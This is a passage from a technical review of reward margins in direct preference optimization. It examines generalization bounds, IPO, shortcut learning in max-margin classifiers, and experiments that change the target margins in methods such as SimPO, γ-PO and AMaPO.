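Here g(x) is the embedding, ΔW is the change in the last layer's weights relative to the reference model, and ΔW₊ and ΔW₋ are the rows of ΔW for the preferred and dispreferred words.

This margin is proportional to both β and ΔW. Doubling β when computing the margins doubles all of them, although the model is unchanged. Doubling ΔW also doubles every margin, but none changes sign, so preference accuracy measured by reward margin stays the same. Dividing the margin m by both β and the overall size of ΔW gives a normalized margin that neither doubling affects. If training increases the reward margins but not the normalized ones, it has only moved the model further in the same direction.

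Scaling up ΔW can still change what the model writes. Suppose "Yes" is the preferred answer, the reference model favors "No" by 3 in log-probability, and training has shifted the gap by 2 toward "Yes". The trained model still favors "No" by 1. Doubling ΔW makes the shift 4, so the model favors "Yes" by 1 and its raw ranking is now correct. But doubling ΔW also doubles shifts in the wrong direction, so a shift of 2 toward the harmful answer on an unfamiliar prompt becomes 4.

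In a real run, training changes every layer and responses have many words. Doubling β still doubles every reported margin exactly, but doubling the weight change no longer has such a simple effect.

### How margins grow in Im and Li's model

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) analyzes DPO in this last-layer setting. It is a revised version of *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, and its error bound holds with far less data than the original bound.

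The theorems assume that the training prompts fall into K pairs of clusters, one pair for each value the model should learn. For the value "risk-averse", one cluster holds statements about playing it safe and the other holds statements about enjoying large risks. Each prompt asks whether the model would say the statement, and the model should respond positively to the first cluster (e.g. "Yes") and negatively to the second (e.g. "No"). Each cluster has Q training samples, so there are N = 2KQ in total. The embeddings in the two clusters scatter around b + c and b − c, where b is a component shared by all prompts and c is a direction specific to that value. The directions for different values are perpendicular.

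For training pair j, the reward margin then grows at the rate

dmⱼ/dt = (β² / τN) · Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ) · sᵢⱼ · [g(xᵢ) · g(xⱼ)]

The sum runs over all training pairs i, and τ sets the speed of learning. The factor σ(−mᵢ) is the gradient weight from the DPO loss. The factor sᵢⱼ is 2 if pairs i and j have the same preferred and dispreferred words, −2 if these are swapped, and 0 if the pairs have no words in common. The last factor is the dot product of the two embeddings, which is large when the prompts are similar.

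If b has length ¼ and there is no scatter, a pair from the same cluster contributes 2 × 1.06, or about 2.1. A pair from the opposite cluster contributes (−2) × (−0.94), or about 1.9. Learning to answer "No" to risky statements therefore also strengthens "Yes" for cautious ones. A pair about another value contributes at most 0.06 if the two pairs share one answer word, so most of a pair's margin comes from other pairs about the same value.

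In this model, the margin on a new prompt follows the same equation, with the new prompt's embedding in place of g(xⱼ). How well a training margin carries over therefore depends on the new embedding's dot products with the training embeddings. If disguising a harmful request halves all of these dot products, it also halves the request's margin. If the disguised request's embedding is at right angles to all the training embeddings, its margin stays at zero however wide the training margins become. If the dot products have the wrong sign, further training makes the harmful answer more likely.

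### What the guarantee covers

Under certain conditions on the data, Im and Li prove that every training margin stays between the lines β²t/(8Kτ) and 5β²t/(Kτ) until the upper line reaches ln 3 (about 1.10). At that point, all training margins lie between 0.027 and 1.10.

The limit of ln 3 comes from the gradient weights. Every pair starts with a weight of ½, and a pair with margin ln 3 has a weight of ¼. As long as all margins are below ln 3, the weights are within a factor of two of each other, so interference from other values is at most three-eighths as large as the contribution from the pair's own value. Beyond ln 3 the weights can differ more, and the proof no longer works. The original version of the paper has the same limit.

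At that moment, the share of new pairs from the training distribution with a negative or zero reward margin satisfies

error ≤ 2KQ² · e^(−Q/45)

The exponent in the original version was −Q^(1/4)/6, so with ten values the bound fell below 1 only at about 7 billion samples per cluster. In the revised version, the bound falls below 1 at about 730 samples per cluster and is roughly 0.05 at 875. Increasing the number of values, K, from 10 to 20 raises the number of samples needed by only about 35 per cluster, because that number grows with the logarithm of K.

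These figures leave out the chance that the theorem fails on a particular sample of training data. For ten values, the probability of success given in the paper's main statement is above zero only when each cluster has at least 160,000 samples. A more detailed version in the appendix lowers this threshold to about 3,200 when an answer word can appear in up to four preferences. That is 64,000 preference pairs in total, a realistic size for a preference dataset.

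The assumptions about the clusters are harder to meet. The standard deviation in each direction can be at most 1/(32√Q), and the embedding can have at most 5Q dimensions, so the average squared distance from a cluster's center can't exceed 0.005. For real embeddings of persona statements, scaled to an average length of 1, Im and Li measured 0.227, more than 40 times as much. They consider this small enough to support a Gaussian model of the clusters, but it is far above the main theorem's limit. The appendix version allows clusters eight times as wide but requires many more samples.

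Im and Li also trained all layers of several models on Anthropic's persona dataset, using 90% of the statements for training and the rest for testing. The table shows the results for two of the models at the end of training.

| Number of values | Mistral 7B: training margin | Mistral 7B: test error | Qwen3 8B: training margin | Qwen3 8B: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 0% | 0.65 | 0% |
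| 2 | 1.87 | 0.8% | 0.60 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.85 | 3.6% | 0.44 | 9.8% |
| 8 | 1.73 | 5.6% | 0.23 | 18.3% |

Within each model, larger margins go with lower test error, but Im and Li varied the number of values, not the margin. More values made the task harder, which could have separately lowered the margins and raised the error. Comparing the models suggests that the size of the margin isn't what matters, since Qwen had no test errors at a margin of 0.65, while Mistral had an error rate of 5.6% at 1.73. The sets of values also weren't nested (the single value, rule utilitarianism, isn't among the eight), so some of the increase in error may come from harder values.

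The theorem gives the generalization hypothesis only limited support. It shows that positive margins can extend to new prompts of the same kind after brief training. Neither β nor the size of the margins appears in the error bound, and a larger β only makes the margins reach ln 3 sooner. All of Mistral's final margins are above ln 3, where the theorem can't be used to predict whether widening them further helps. Im and Li also note that the guarantee applies only within the training distribution, since a new prompt's similarity to the training prompts may mean little if the training set doesn't represent it well.

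### A bound with a target for each pair

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, prove a bound in which the target margins appear explicitly. It applies to a linear reward model, which scores a pair by multiplying a weight vector w by the difference between the two responses' features. Write mᵢ for that score on pair i and γᵢ for the pair's target margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every w of length at most Λ,

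test error ≤ L / ln 2 + (2ΛR/n) · √(Σ 1/γᵢ²) + √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

L is the average of log(1 + e^(−(mᵢ − γᵢ))) over the n training pairs, and R is the maximum length of a feature difference. The first term measures how far the pairs exceed their targets, the second measures complexity, and the third accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

With 10,000 pairs, R = 1, Λ = 10 and a target of 1 for every pair, the complexity term is 0.20. Raising every target to 2 halves the term to 0.10, but the model may need larger weights to keep exceeding the higher targets. If Λ doubles as well, the term returns to 0.20. The targets matter only relative to the size of the weights that Λ permits, so this bound too depends on a normalized margin.

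The first term does change when the scores and targets both double, because the logistic loss depends on scale. That dependence enters only at the last step of the proof. The previous step uses a ramp loss, which is 1 (a full error) if a pair's score is zero or less, 0 if the score reaches the target, and in between otherwise. Doubling the score and target together leaves the ramp loss unchanged. The final bound is looser because a pair that exactly reaches its target has a ramp loss of 0 but contributes 1 to L / ln 2, as much as a full error under the ramp loss. Its contribution falls to 0.07 only when its score exceeds the target by 3.

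Small targets loosen the bound. If one of the 10,000 targets is 0.01 and the rest are 1, that single pair doubles the sum under the square root, and the complexity term rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Boosting bounds that use the whole margin distribution allow a few bad examples to be counted as errors, but this bound doesn't.

Chittepu and colleagues developed the theorem alongside a training method called DPO-PoP. An annotator looks at two preference pairs and marks the one with the clearer preference, and the model's current margin on the weaker pair becomes the target for the stronger one. They give several reasons why the theorem doesn't cover DPO-PoP. The theorem assumes a linear reward function and fixed, strictly positive targets, with each example's features and target drawn independently of the other examples. DPO-PoP takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the model, so they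 change during training. It also limits targets to a range that includes zero, and a single target of zero makes the theorem's complexity term infinite. Finally, it uses the same preference in several comparisons, so the training examples aren't independent.

They therefore treat the bound as intuition. One method of choosing the comparisons includes more strong preferences, which gives larger targets and a smaller complexity term. Models trained with this method did better on benchmarks that differ from the training data, but the other method was more accurate on test data close to the training data. The theorem would suggest an advantage for the first method on the close data instead, because the theorem covers only new examples from the training distribution.

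### When the best margin is infinite

Both theorems leave open what happens when DPO keeps training. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues studied the endpoint by writing DPO as one case of a more general objective:

maximize the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − β · (distance from the reference model)

Ψ can be any function that never decreases. The average is taken over responses y from the trained model and comparison responses y′. The distance is the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's. The solution has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, except that a response's average value of Ψ replaces its score r.

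When preferences follow Bradley–Terry, DPO and RLHF both correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. This function rewards improvement very unevenly. Raising the chance of being preferred from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and they stay infinite when divided by β, so when one response is always preferred, DPO's optimal margin is infinite whatever β is.

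Their remedy is to use Ψ(q) = q, which can't exceed 1. The result is identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss on a pair is

(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the relative log-probability change between the two responses since the reference model. The reward margin is βh, so IPO sets a target of ½ for every pair at any β. Unlike DPO's loss, this one rises again once the margin passes the target, so training pulls an overly large margin back. The worked pair from the start, which had a margin of 2 at β = 0.1, would lose three-quarters of it.

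Under IPO, β determines how far the model moves from the reference model. Suppose there are two responses, the reference model gives each a 50% probability, and raters always prefer the first. IPO's optimum gives the first response 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, while DPO's gives it 100% at all three values. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same contrast after training small models for 18,000 steps on three options, where the first was preferred to both others and the second to the third. DPO always ended with nearly all the probability on the first option, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model when β was large.

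Chen and colleagues point out that IPO corrects a wrong ranking only if its fixed target change of 1/(2β) is larger than the reference model's bias toward the dispreferred response. In the worked pair that bias was 30, but at β = 0.1 the target change is 5. IPO could therefore reach zero loss on this pair and still leave the model much more likely to write the worse response than the better one. Correcting the ranking would take a β below 0.017, which would also let the model move much further on every other pair.

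The target also constrains only the responses that appear in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single optimum when the data cover every response the reference model can produce, and they use an example with three responses to show that it can otherwise have more than one. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and the data contain only comparisons where A beats B. At β = 0.1, IPO requires A to be 148 times as likely as B. The model can satisfy this with 99.3% on A and almost nothing on C, or with 15% on A and 85% on C. Both have zero loss and the same reward margin. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that with such partial coverage, a model that minimizes the IPO loss can have infinite KL divergence from the reference model. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of the responses a language model can write, so limiting the margin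 doesn't by itself keep the model's behavior close to the reference.

### Maximum margins and shortcuts

Safe behavior on unfamiliar prompts depends on which features produce the margin. Theorists have studied this mostly in linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add the results. Their findings are relevant to DPO because its loss has the same form as the usual loss for these classifiers, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier can separate the data, long enough gradient descent on this loss brings the weights close to the maximum-margin direction, which gives the largest possible minimum margin for weights of a given size. In the last-layer model above, DPO on separable pairs would do the same, so very long training would increase the normalized minimum margin as well as the scale.

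Such a classifier can still rely on a shortcut. In a standard example, a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand fails when the animals swap backgrounds. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why this happens even when the animal's shape always identifies it. They considered only tasks that should be easy, where the reliable feature determines the label perfectly and has the same distribution in training and testing. The shortcut takes only two values, and once the label is known, it gives no further information about the reliable feature.

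The maximum-margin classifier avoids this failure in the simplest such task, where the only features are the animal and the background and the training data contain all four combinations, though in unequal numbers. It ignores the background, because any weight on it would reduce the margin of the animals on the unusual background. But it did use a shortcut in a more complex task, in which Nagarajan and colleagues classified handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. They represented each image by many random features and added one two-valued shortcut. Test accuracy, measured with the shortcut reversed, fell steadily as they raised the share of training images on which the shortcut matched the label from 50% to 100%.

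They trace such failures to two imbalances in the data. The geometric imbalance is that fitting a few exceptions takes smaller weights than fitting the whole data set. The statistical imbalance affects classifiers whose training stops after a finite time, before they approach the maximum-margin direction. They prove that in easy tasks with neither imbalance, these classifiers don't rely on the shortcut.

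A small calculation shows how the geometric imbalance works. Take 100 training points, each with three kinds of features:

- a stable feature of size 1 that always matches the label
- a shortcut of size 3 that matches the label on 90 points and has the opposite sign on the other 10
- a private coordinate of size 10 that is nonzero only for that point, so a weight on it lets the classifier memorize the point

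In a preference dataset, these could be whether an answer is actually safe, whether it opens with an apology, and whether it contains a phrase that occurs in only one pair.

The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training point a margin of at least 1. Its weights are 0.298 on the stable feature and 0.169 on the shortcut. The weight on each point's private coordinate is 0.020 if the shortcut matches that point's label and 0.121 if it doesn't. For the 90 ordinary points, the stable feature contributes 0.30 to the margin, the shortcut 0.51 and memorization 0.20. For the 10 exceptions, the contributions are 0.30, −0.51 and 1.21. Each set sums to 1, up to rounding. Without the shortcut, the maximum-margin weights are 0.5 on the stable feature and 0.05 on every private coordinate.

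Dividing by the length of the weight vector, 0.546 with the shortcut and 0.707 without it, gives the normalized margins.

| Points | With the shortcut | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Training, shortcut matches the label | 1.83 | 1.41 |
| Training, shortcut reversed | 1.83 | 1.41 |
| New, shortcut matches the label | 1.47 | 0.71 |
| New, shortcut reversed | −0.38 | 0.71 |

The classifier that uses the shortcut has a larger margin on every training point, yet it misclassifies every new point whose shortcut is reversed. New points don't benefit from memorization, so for them the shortcut outweighs the stable feature. Scaling up the weights makes the classifier more confident in these errors but corrects none of them.

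On held-out data from the training distribution, the classifier that uses the shortcut has a higher average normalized margin than the one that doesn't (1.29 versus 0.71) but lower accuracy (90% versus 100%). A researcher who chose between them by average held-out margin would pick the worse one. If the unfamiliar data contain only reversed shortcuts, the shortcut classifier's accuracy falls to zero.

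The maximum-margin classifier uses the shortcut only because it can memorize. The private coordinates let it fit the 10 exceptions individually and use the shortcut to widen the margins of the other 90 points. Without those coordinates, it would put no weight on the shortcut, just as in the task with cows and camels. Large language models also have an enormous capacity to memorize.

### Losses that favor equal margins

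In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same failure with random noise in place of the private coordinates. They trained a linear model on 1,000 points with 300 features: a stable feature of size 1, a shortcut of size 10 that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified all training points correctly but fewer than 40% of the test points. It was right on about 90% of the test points where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the others.

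They also prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if there are few exceptions, enough noise features and a large enough shortcut. The proof builds weights by multiplying each exception's noise by its label and adding up the results. These weights raise the exceptions' margins in proportion to the number of noise features, d, but disturb the other points' margins only in proportion to √d. With enough noise features, the classifier can therefore memorize the exceptions with relatively little effect on the other points' margins. The theorem doesn't require more weights than training points, as earlier explanations of shortcut learning often did. But it leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't show how many noise features are enough for a given data set.

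Puli and colleagues propose giving all training points the same margin instead of making the smallest margin as large as possible. A classifier that relies on a shortcut tends to have larger margins where the shortcut matches the label than where it doesn't, so requiring equal margins should discourage use of the shortcut. They prove that a linear classifier with fewer weights than training points uses only the stable feature if it gives every point exactly the same margin. Weights that use only the stable feature can produce equal margins, and because each point adds an equation and there are more equations than weights, no other set of weights can.

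Their margin-control losses fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise. One of them, σ-damp, multiplies the margin by 1 − σ(margin/T) before computing the logistic loss. The product peaks at 0.278T when the margin is about 1.28T, so widening the margin further raises the loss. Another, σ-stitch, reflects the margin once it passes the threshold, and the remaining two add a penalty for large outputs. IPO's squared loss also falls and then rises, with the same target for every pair. Adding a target margin to DPO doesn't have this effect, because the loss keeps falling after the margin passes the target.

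Equal margins don't necessarily remove the shortcut when a model can memorize every training point. The calculation above had 102 weights for 100 points, and the maximum-margin classifier already gave every training point the same margin. Its weights are the smallest that produce equal margins of that size, so preferring small weights wouldn't remove the shortcut either. IPO applied to a linear model with these features would find the same direction and fail on the same new points. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal margins don't determine a unique classifier when there are more weights than points, and they rely on experiments to show that their losses still help.

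Those experiments used three data sets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the background is a shortcut for the type of bird. In CelebA, a person's gender is a shortcut for hair color. In CivilComments, mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for whether a comment is toxic. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut, averaged over two training runs. The ranges cover the four margin-control losses.

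| Loss | Shortcut labels in validation data | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Margin control | Yes | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Logistic | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Margin control | No | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat the logistic loss on every data set, whether or not the researchers could use shortcut labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. With only two runs each, small differences between the four losses mean little, and on CelebA the logistic loss varied widely between runs. But the improvement was consistent and came from penalizing wide margins. This is the closest this line of research comes to directly testing the overfitting hypothesis, and the results favor it.

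The logistic loss also did better when training happened to keep margins small. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The best model came from a run with high values of both, stopped after 13 passes through the data. Its loss was then about 0.4, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.7, whether or not the shortcut matched the label. Puli and colleagues suggest that unstable training kept the margins from growing, as their own losses do. They didn't vary the margin separately from the other settings, so this remains an interpretation.

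None of these models learned from preference pairs, and the argument for equal margins assumes that some stable feature determines every label. That may be nearly true when one answer is a working poison recipe and the other is a refusal, but raters disagree on most pairs. Wills and colleagues showed that the best margin equals the log-odds of the true preference, so when raters disagree, each pair needs a different margin. A loss that makes all margins equal would fit some preferences too strongly and others too weakly.

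## Experiments that change the margin the loss demands

Puli and colleagues' image and text classifiers did better when the loss kept their margins small. Most experiments on language models instead try to enlarge margins. They add a target margin to the loss, so that training keeps increasing a pair's margin after plain DPO would have nearly stopped, and then measure the quality of the model's answers. Since the experimenter sets the target, these experiments test the effect of margins more directly than comparisons between models whose margins happen to differ.

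### What a target does to the gradient

Adding a target margin γ to the DPO loss changes the gradient weight of a pair with reward margin m from σ(−m) to σ(γ − m). When m is 3, a target of 2 raises the weight from 0.047 to 0.27, the same weight plain DPO gives a pair with a margin of 1.

| Reward margin | Weight without a target | Weight with a target of 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 1.04 times |
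| 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.27 | 5.7 times |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 7.1 times |

The increase is largest for pairs with wide margins, where it approaches a factor of e², or about 7.4. The weights of pairs that training has moved in the wrong direction increase by almost nothing, because they are already close to 1. A constant target therefore mainly makes easy pairs keep influencing training for longer.

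A target also changes the best margin when raters disagree. If 80% of raters prefer y₊ and the data record every rater's choice, the best margin is 1.39 without a target and about 3.1 with a target of 2. At a margin of 3.1, the model predicts that 96% of raters prefer y₊, so it would overstate their agreement even with perfect data.

### Raising the margin on every pair

Meng and colleagues (2024) tested a range of values for SimPO's constant target margin. As the target grew, preference accuracy kept rising even after answer quality, measured by win rate on AlpacaEval 2, began to fall. The preferred responses also became less probable. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model to compare two models' answers to 805 instructions, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

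ODPO, also from 2024, sets each pair's target margin from the rated gap between its two responses. Amini and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model to compare ODPO and DPO at similar divergences. ODPO usually gave the better trade-off, especially with few preference pairs. But in their sentiment task, the classifier that supplied the rated gaps also scored the results, so the model may have learned some of the classifier's quirks.

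A more recent sweep of SimPO's target margin shows that a large target can badly hurt performance. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on two kinds of data, one with narrow gaps between the responses and one with wide gaps, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

| Data | β | Win rate, target 6 | Win rate, target 3 | Win rate, target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gaps | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
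| Wide gaps | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that data with narrow gaps need a small target. But β also differs between the rows. SimPO multiplies the average log-probability per token by β, so meeting a target of γ takes a per-token gap of γ/β. On the narrow-gap data, a target of 6 takes a per-token gap of 3, which makes the preferred response's average token about 20 times as probable as the other's. On the wide-gap data, the same target takes a per-token gap of only 0.6, or 1.8 times. The largest per-token gap required on the wide-gap data is thus about the same as the smallest on the narrow-gap data, where the model also did well. The collapse may have come from the size of the required per-token gap rather than the type of data.

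Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, raised margins with a separate term added to the DPO loss:

λ · σ((δ_med − δ)/α)

Here δ is the pair's log-probability gap, δ_med is the median gap after an earlier training run, and α is 125. The large α keeps this term's gradient nearly constant over a wide range of gaps. With λ = 2 and β = 0.1, a pair near the median gets a larger gradient from this term than from the DPO loss once its reward margin passes about 3.2.

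Ru and colleagues tried λ from 0 to 3 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Margins and preference accuracy rose with λ, but the win rate peaked at λ = 2, the same pattern Meng and colleagues found. Preference accuracy changed by only about 1.5 percentage points over the sweep. Ru and colleagues suggest that the extra term overshadowed the main loss at λ = 3.

The complete RMO method raised raw win rates over DPO by 3.0 to 5.7 points on four small models, with GPT-4o as the judge. But RMO also filters out doubtful pairs and mixes wide and narrow gaps in each batch. Eight comparisons, two for each model, added only the margin term, with the same batches and no filtering. Seven showed small gains. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.5, and each win rate had a standard error of about 1.7.

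### Which pairs should get the larger target?

A constant target requires the same margin whether the rejected answer is slightly clumsy or dangerous. Several methods instead set larger targets for pairs with clearer preferences. In γ-PO, Sun and colleagues choose the targets during training by minimizing the loss plus a penalty for uneven targets. Lowering the target reduces the loss most on pairs with small margins, so these pairs get smaller targets.

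Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 points on Llama 3, 1.9 on Mistral, 1.1 on Gemma 2 and 5.7 on Qwen 2.5. The standard errors of the raw win rates were about 1.4 points, so only the Qwen result is clearly larger than the noise.

Sun and colleagues attribute γ-PO's benefit to robustness against unreliable labels, and they tested this by flipping some of the labels used to train Mistral. If they are right, γ-PO's advantage over SimPO should grow as more labels are flipped. Averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another set of judged prompts, the advantage was 2.1 points with no flips, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20%. Both methods also scored about 4 points lower with the noise, so robustness to random flips doesn't explain the gain.

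Chittepu and colleagues compared several kinds of target on the same preference data with six random seeds each, which makes their experiment one of the more informative ones. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of answers scored by language models. The "rated gap" row below is equivalent to ODPO with a scaling factor of 1. For DPO-PoP, they chose which preferences to compare either at random or by matching every preference with weaker ones. UltraRM is a reward model, and RewardBench is a public set of response pairs that tests how well models rank answers.

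| Target | Preference accuracy | UltraRM win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | RewardBench safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 71.2% | – | 11.7% | 71.5% |
| 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% | 71.2% |
| Rated gap | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% | 75.7% |
| DPO-PoP, weaker matches | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% | 81.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random matches | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% | 81.9% |

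The constant target raised UltraRM scores but did not change any other measure. UltraRM and the models were trained on the same dataset, UltraFeedback, so UltraRM may reward features that carry less weight with other judges. However, Chittepu and colleagues found the same ordering with an independent reward model.

Preference accuracy again predicted answer quality poorly. The version with weaker matches ranked 80% of pairs correctly but wrote worse answers than the version with random matches. Its accuracy rose slightly when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the labels marking which preference was stronger with uninformative ones. The improvement in accuracy therefore probably came from training more often on weak preferences, not from better targets.

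Both versions of DPO-PoP gained about 10 points over DPO in the safety column, but this result didn't carry over to a second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 compared the preferences and each model trained on only 5,000 of them. DPO-PoP with random matches still had a 62.2% win rate according to UltraRM, but its safety accuracy was 62.5%, against 64.1% for DPO. Even the first result doesn't establish that the model wrote safer answers, because RewardBench tests whether a model ranks the safer of two existing answers higher.

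In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) set larger targets when annotators reported stronger preferences. They also use a small network to estimate a scale between ½ and 2 for each prompt. The version called WR subtracts the target from the reward margin and divides the result by this scale, so the scale changes how sharply the loss responds to missing the target without changing the target.

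They also retrained earlier methods under one setup, which provides a check on the original reports. The table gives win rates against DPO on 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, as judged by another reward model, Skywork.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Target from annotated strength | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| γ-PO with DPO | 54.6% | 49.8% |
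| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| WR | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| WR with length normalization | 61.5% | 65.3% |

For the first three methods, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference from DPO in mean reward included zero at both model sizes. Khorasani and colleagues used one random seed and didn't fully retune every baseline, so a baseline might do better with other settings. Still, the results suggest that the benefit of rating-based targets depends heavily on the setup.

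The best method combined strength-based targets, length normalization and the learned scale. On the 8B model, fixing the scale at 1 reduced the method's win rate from 65.3% to 56.6%, so the targets and length normalization alone accounted for less than half of its advantage over DPO. The ranking of methods also depended on the judge and prompts. SimPO beat DPO in the table, but on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 15.3% to DPO's 16.4%.

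Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, did the opposite of these methods and also reported large gains. This method, MADPO, is meant to produce larger margins on pairs with small rated gaps and smaller margins on obvious pairs. It first trains a reward model to estimate the rated gap h and then multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

w = σ(c · h)/σ(h)

Rho proves that under Bradley–Terry, with a perfect reward model, the best reward margin becomes c · h. The coefficient c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones.

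Rho separately tested enlarging margins on hard pairs and shrinking them on easy pairs, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries of Reddit posts, with a language model as the judge. The net win rate (wins minus losses) against the starting model was 42% to 45% for DPO, 80% to 83% with only the larger margins on hard pairs, and 48% to 52% with only the smaller margins on easy pairs.

The formula suggests that the large effect has little to do with wide margins. The "amplification" nearly removes pairs where the reward model scores the recorded loser above the winner. When c is 3, a pair's weight rises to 1.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, but falls to 0.02 if it scores the winner 2 points below. γ-PO also weakens the training signal from pairs the model scores as doubtful, so the two methods could help for the same reason even though they set targets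 in opposite directions.

### Stopping at a target and pulling back

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that existing losses put too much gradient weight on pairs the model already ranks correctly and too little on pairs it ranks incorrectly. The worked pair from the first section illustrates the second problem. At a reward margin of 2, its gradient weight has fallen to 0.12, although the trained model still favors the wrong response by 10 in log-probability.

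AMaPO starts from SimPO's loss and sets a new target for each pair in every batch. Write r for the pair's score difference before the target, and μ and s for the mean and standard deviation of r in the batch. A pair above the mean gets no target. When the mean is positive, a pair below it gets a target of

β · e^(μ(μ − r)/s)

The target and the gradient weight therefore change abruptly at the batch mean. With μ = 1 and β = 3, the setting that worked best, a pair just below the mean has a target of about 3 and a gradient weight of 0.88, while a pair just above it has a weight of 0.27. So AMaPO reduces the gradient on well-ranked pairs without eliminating it, and a correctly ranked pair can still get a target if its score is below average.

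Deng and colleagues measured preference accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs like those in training and on pairs whose prompts and responses both came from a different distribution. Each cell gives the in-distribution accuracy first.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 69.7% → 67.4% | 78.0% → 75.9% | 79.3% → 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 64.7% → 60.3% | 78.1% → 76.3% | 77.3% → 76.9% |
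| Mistral 7B, instruct | 82.2% → 72.9% | 81.4% → 85.6% | 82.9% → 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 79.2% → 66.2% | 84.5% → 93.2% | 84.0% → 94.3% |

AMaPO beat SimPO on the unfamiliar pairs by 5 to 7 points with Mistral but by only about 1 with Llama. SimPO still ranked unfamiliar pairs well despite its constant target, and some of those pairs were evidently easier than the familiar ones. DPO lost accuracy on all four models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, because Deng and colleagues rank responses by the trained model's own probabilities, while DPO trains the change in those probabilities from the reference model.

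They also used RM-Bench, which separates correctness from style. On its hard pairs, the better response has the worse style. DPO ranked only 13% to 19% of these correctly, SimPO 18% to 24% and AMaPO 16% to 25%, while random guessing would give 50%. On easy pairs, where style and correctness agree, all three scored between 86% and 92%. The models therefore relied heavily on style, and redesigning the target barely reduced that reliance.

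An ablation by Deng and colleagues gives mixed evidence for setting the targets of well-ranked pairs to zero. Removing this rule raised the instruction-tuned Llama's length-controlled win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%, but lowered its score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, from 7.2 to 6.7. On the base model, removing the rule lowered the win rate from 26.3% to 22.3%. Overfitting on easy pairs can't have been a general problem in these runs if giving them higher targets sometimes helped.

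ξ-DPO tests a stronger restriction. It replaces the SimPO margin with a ratio between −1 and 1:

(a₊ − a₋)/|a₊ + a₋|

Here a₊ and a₋ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and dispreferred responses. If they are −0.8 and −1.2, the ratio is 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. β cancels, which makes targets easier to compare across runs. But training can raise the ratio by making the model more confident, so it isn't a normalized margin in the sense used for linear classifiers.

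Fan and colleagues set the target ξ from the distribution of ratios before training. On data with narrow gaps they use the 95th percentile, so that nearly all pairs start below the target. One of their runs uses a target of 0.35, which requires the dispreferred response's average log-probability to be about 2.1 times as negative as the preferred one's.

The loss is the squared distance from the target, but it pulls pairs that exceed the target back only very weakly. With this loss, a Llama 3 model reached a length-controlled win rate of 57.5%. Removing the pull gave 57.2%. When the loss pulled those pairs back at full strength, the win rate fell to 21.7%, below the 24.0% of the model before preference training.

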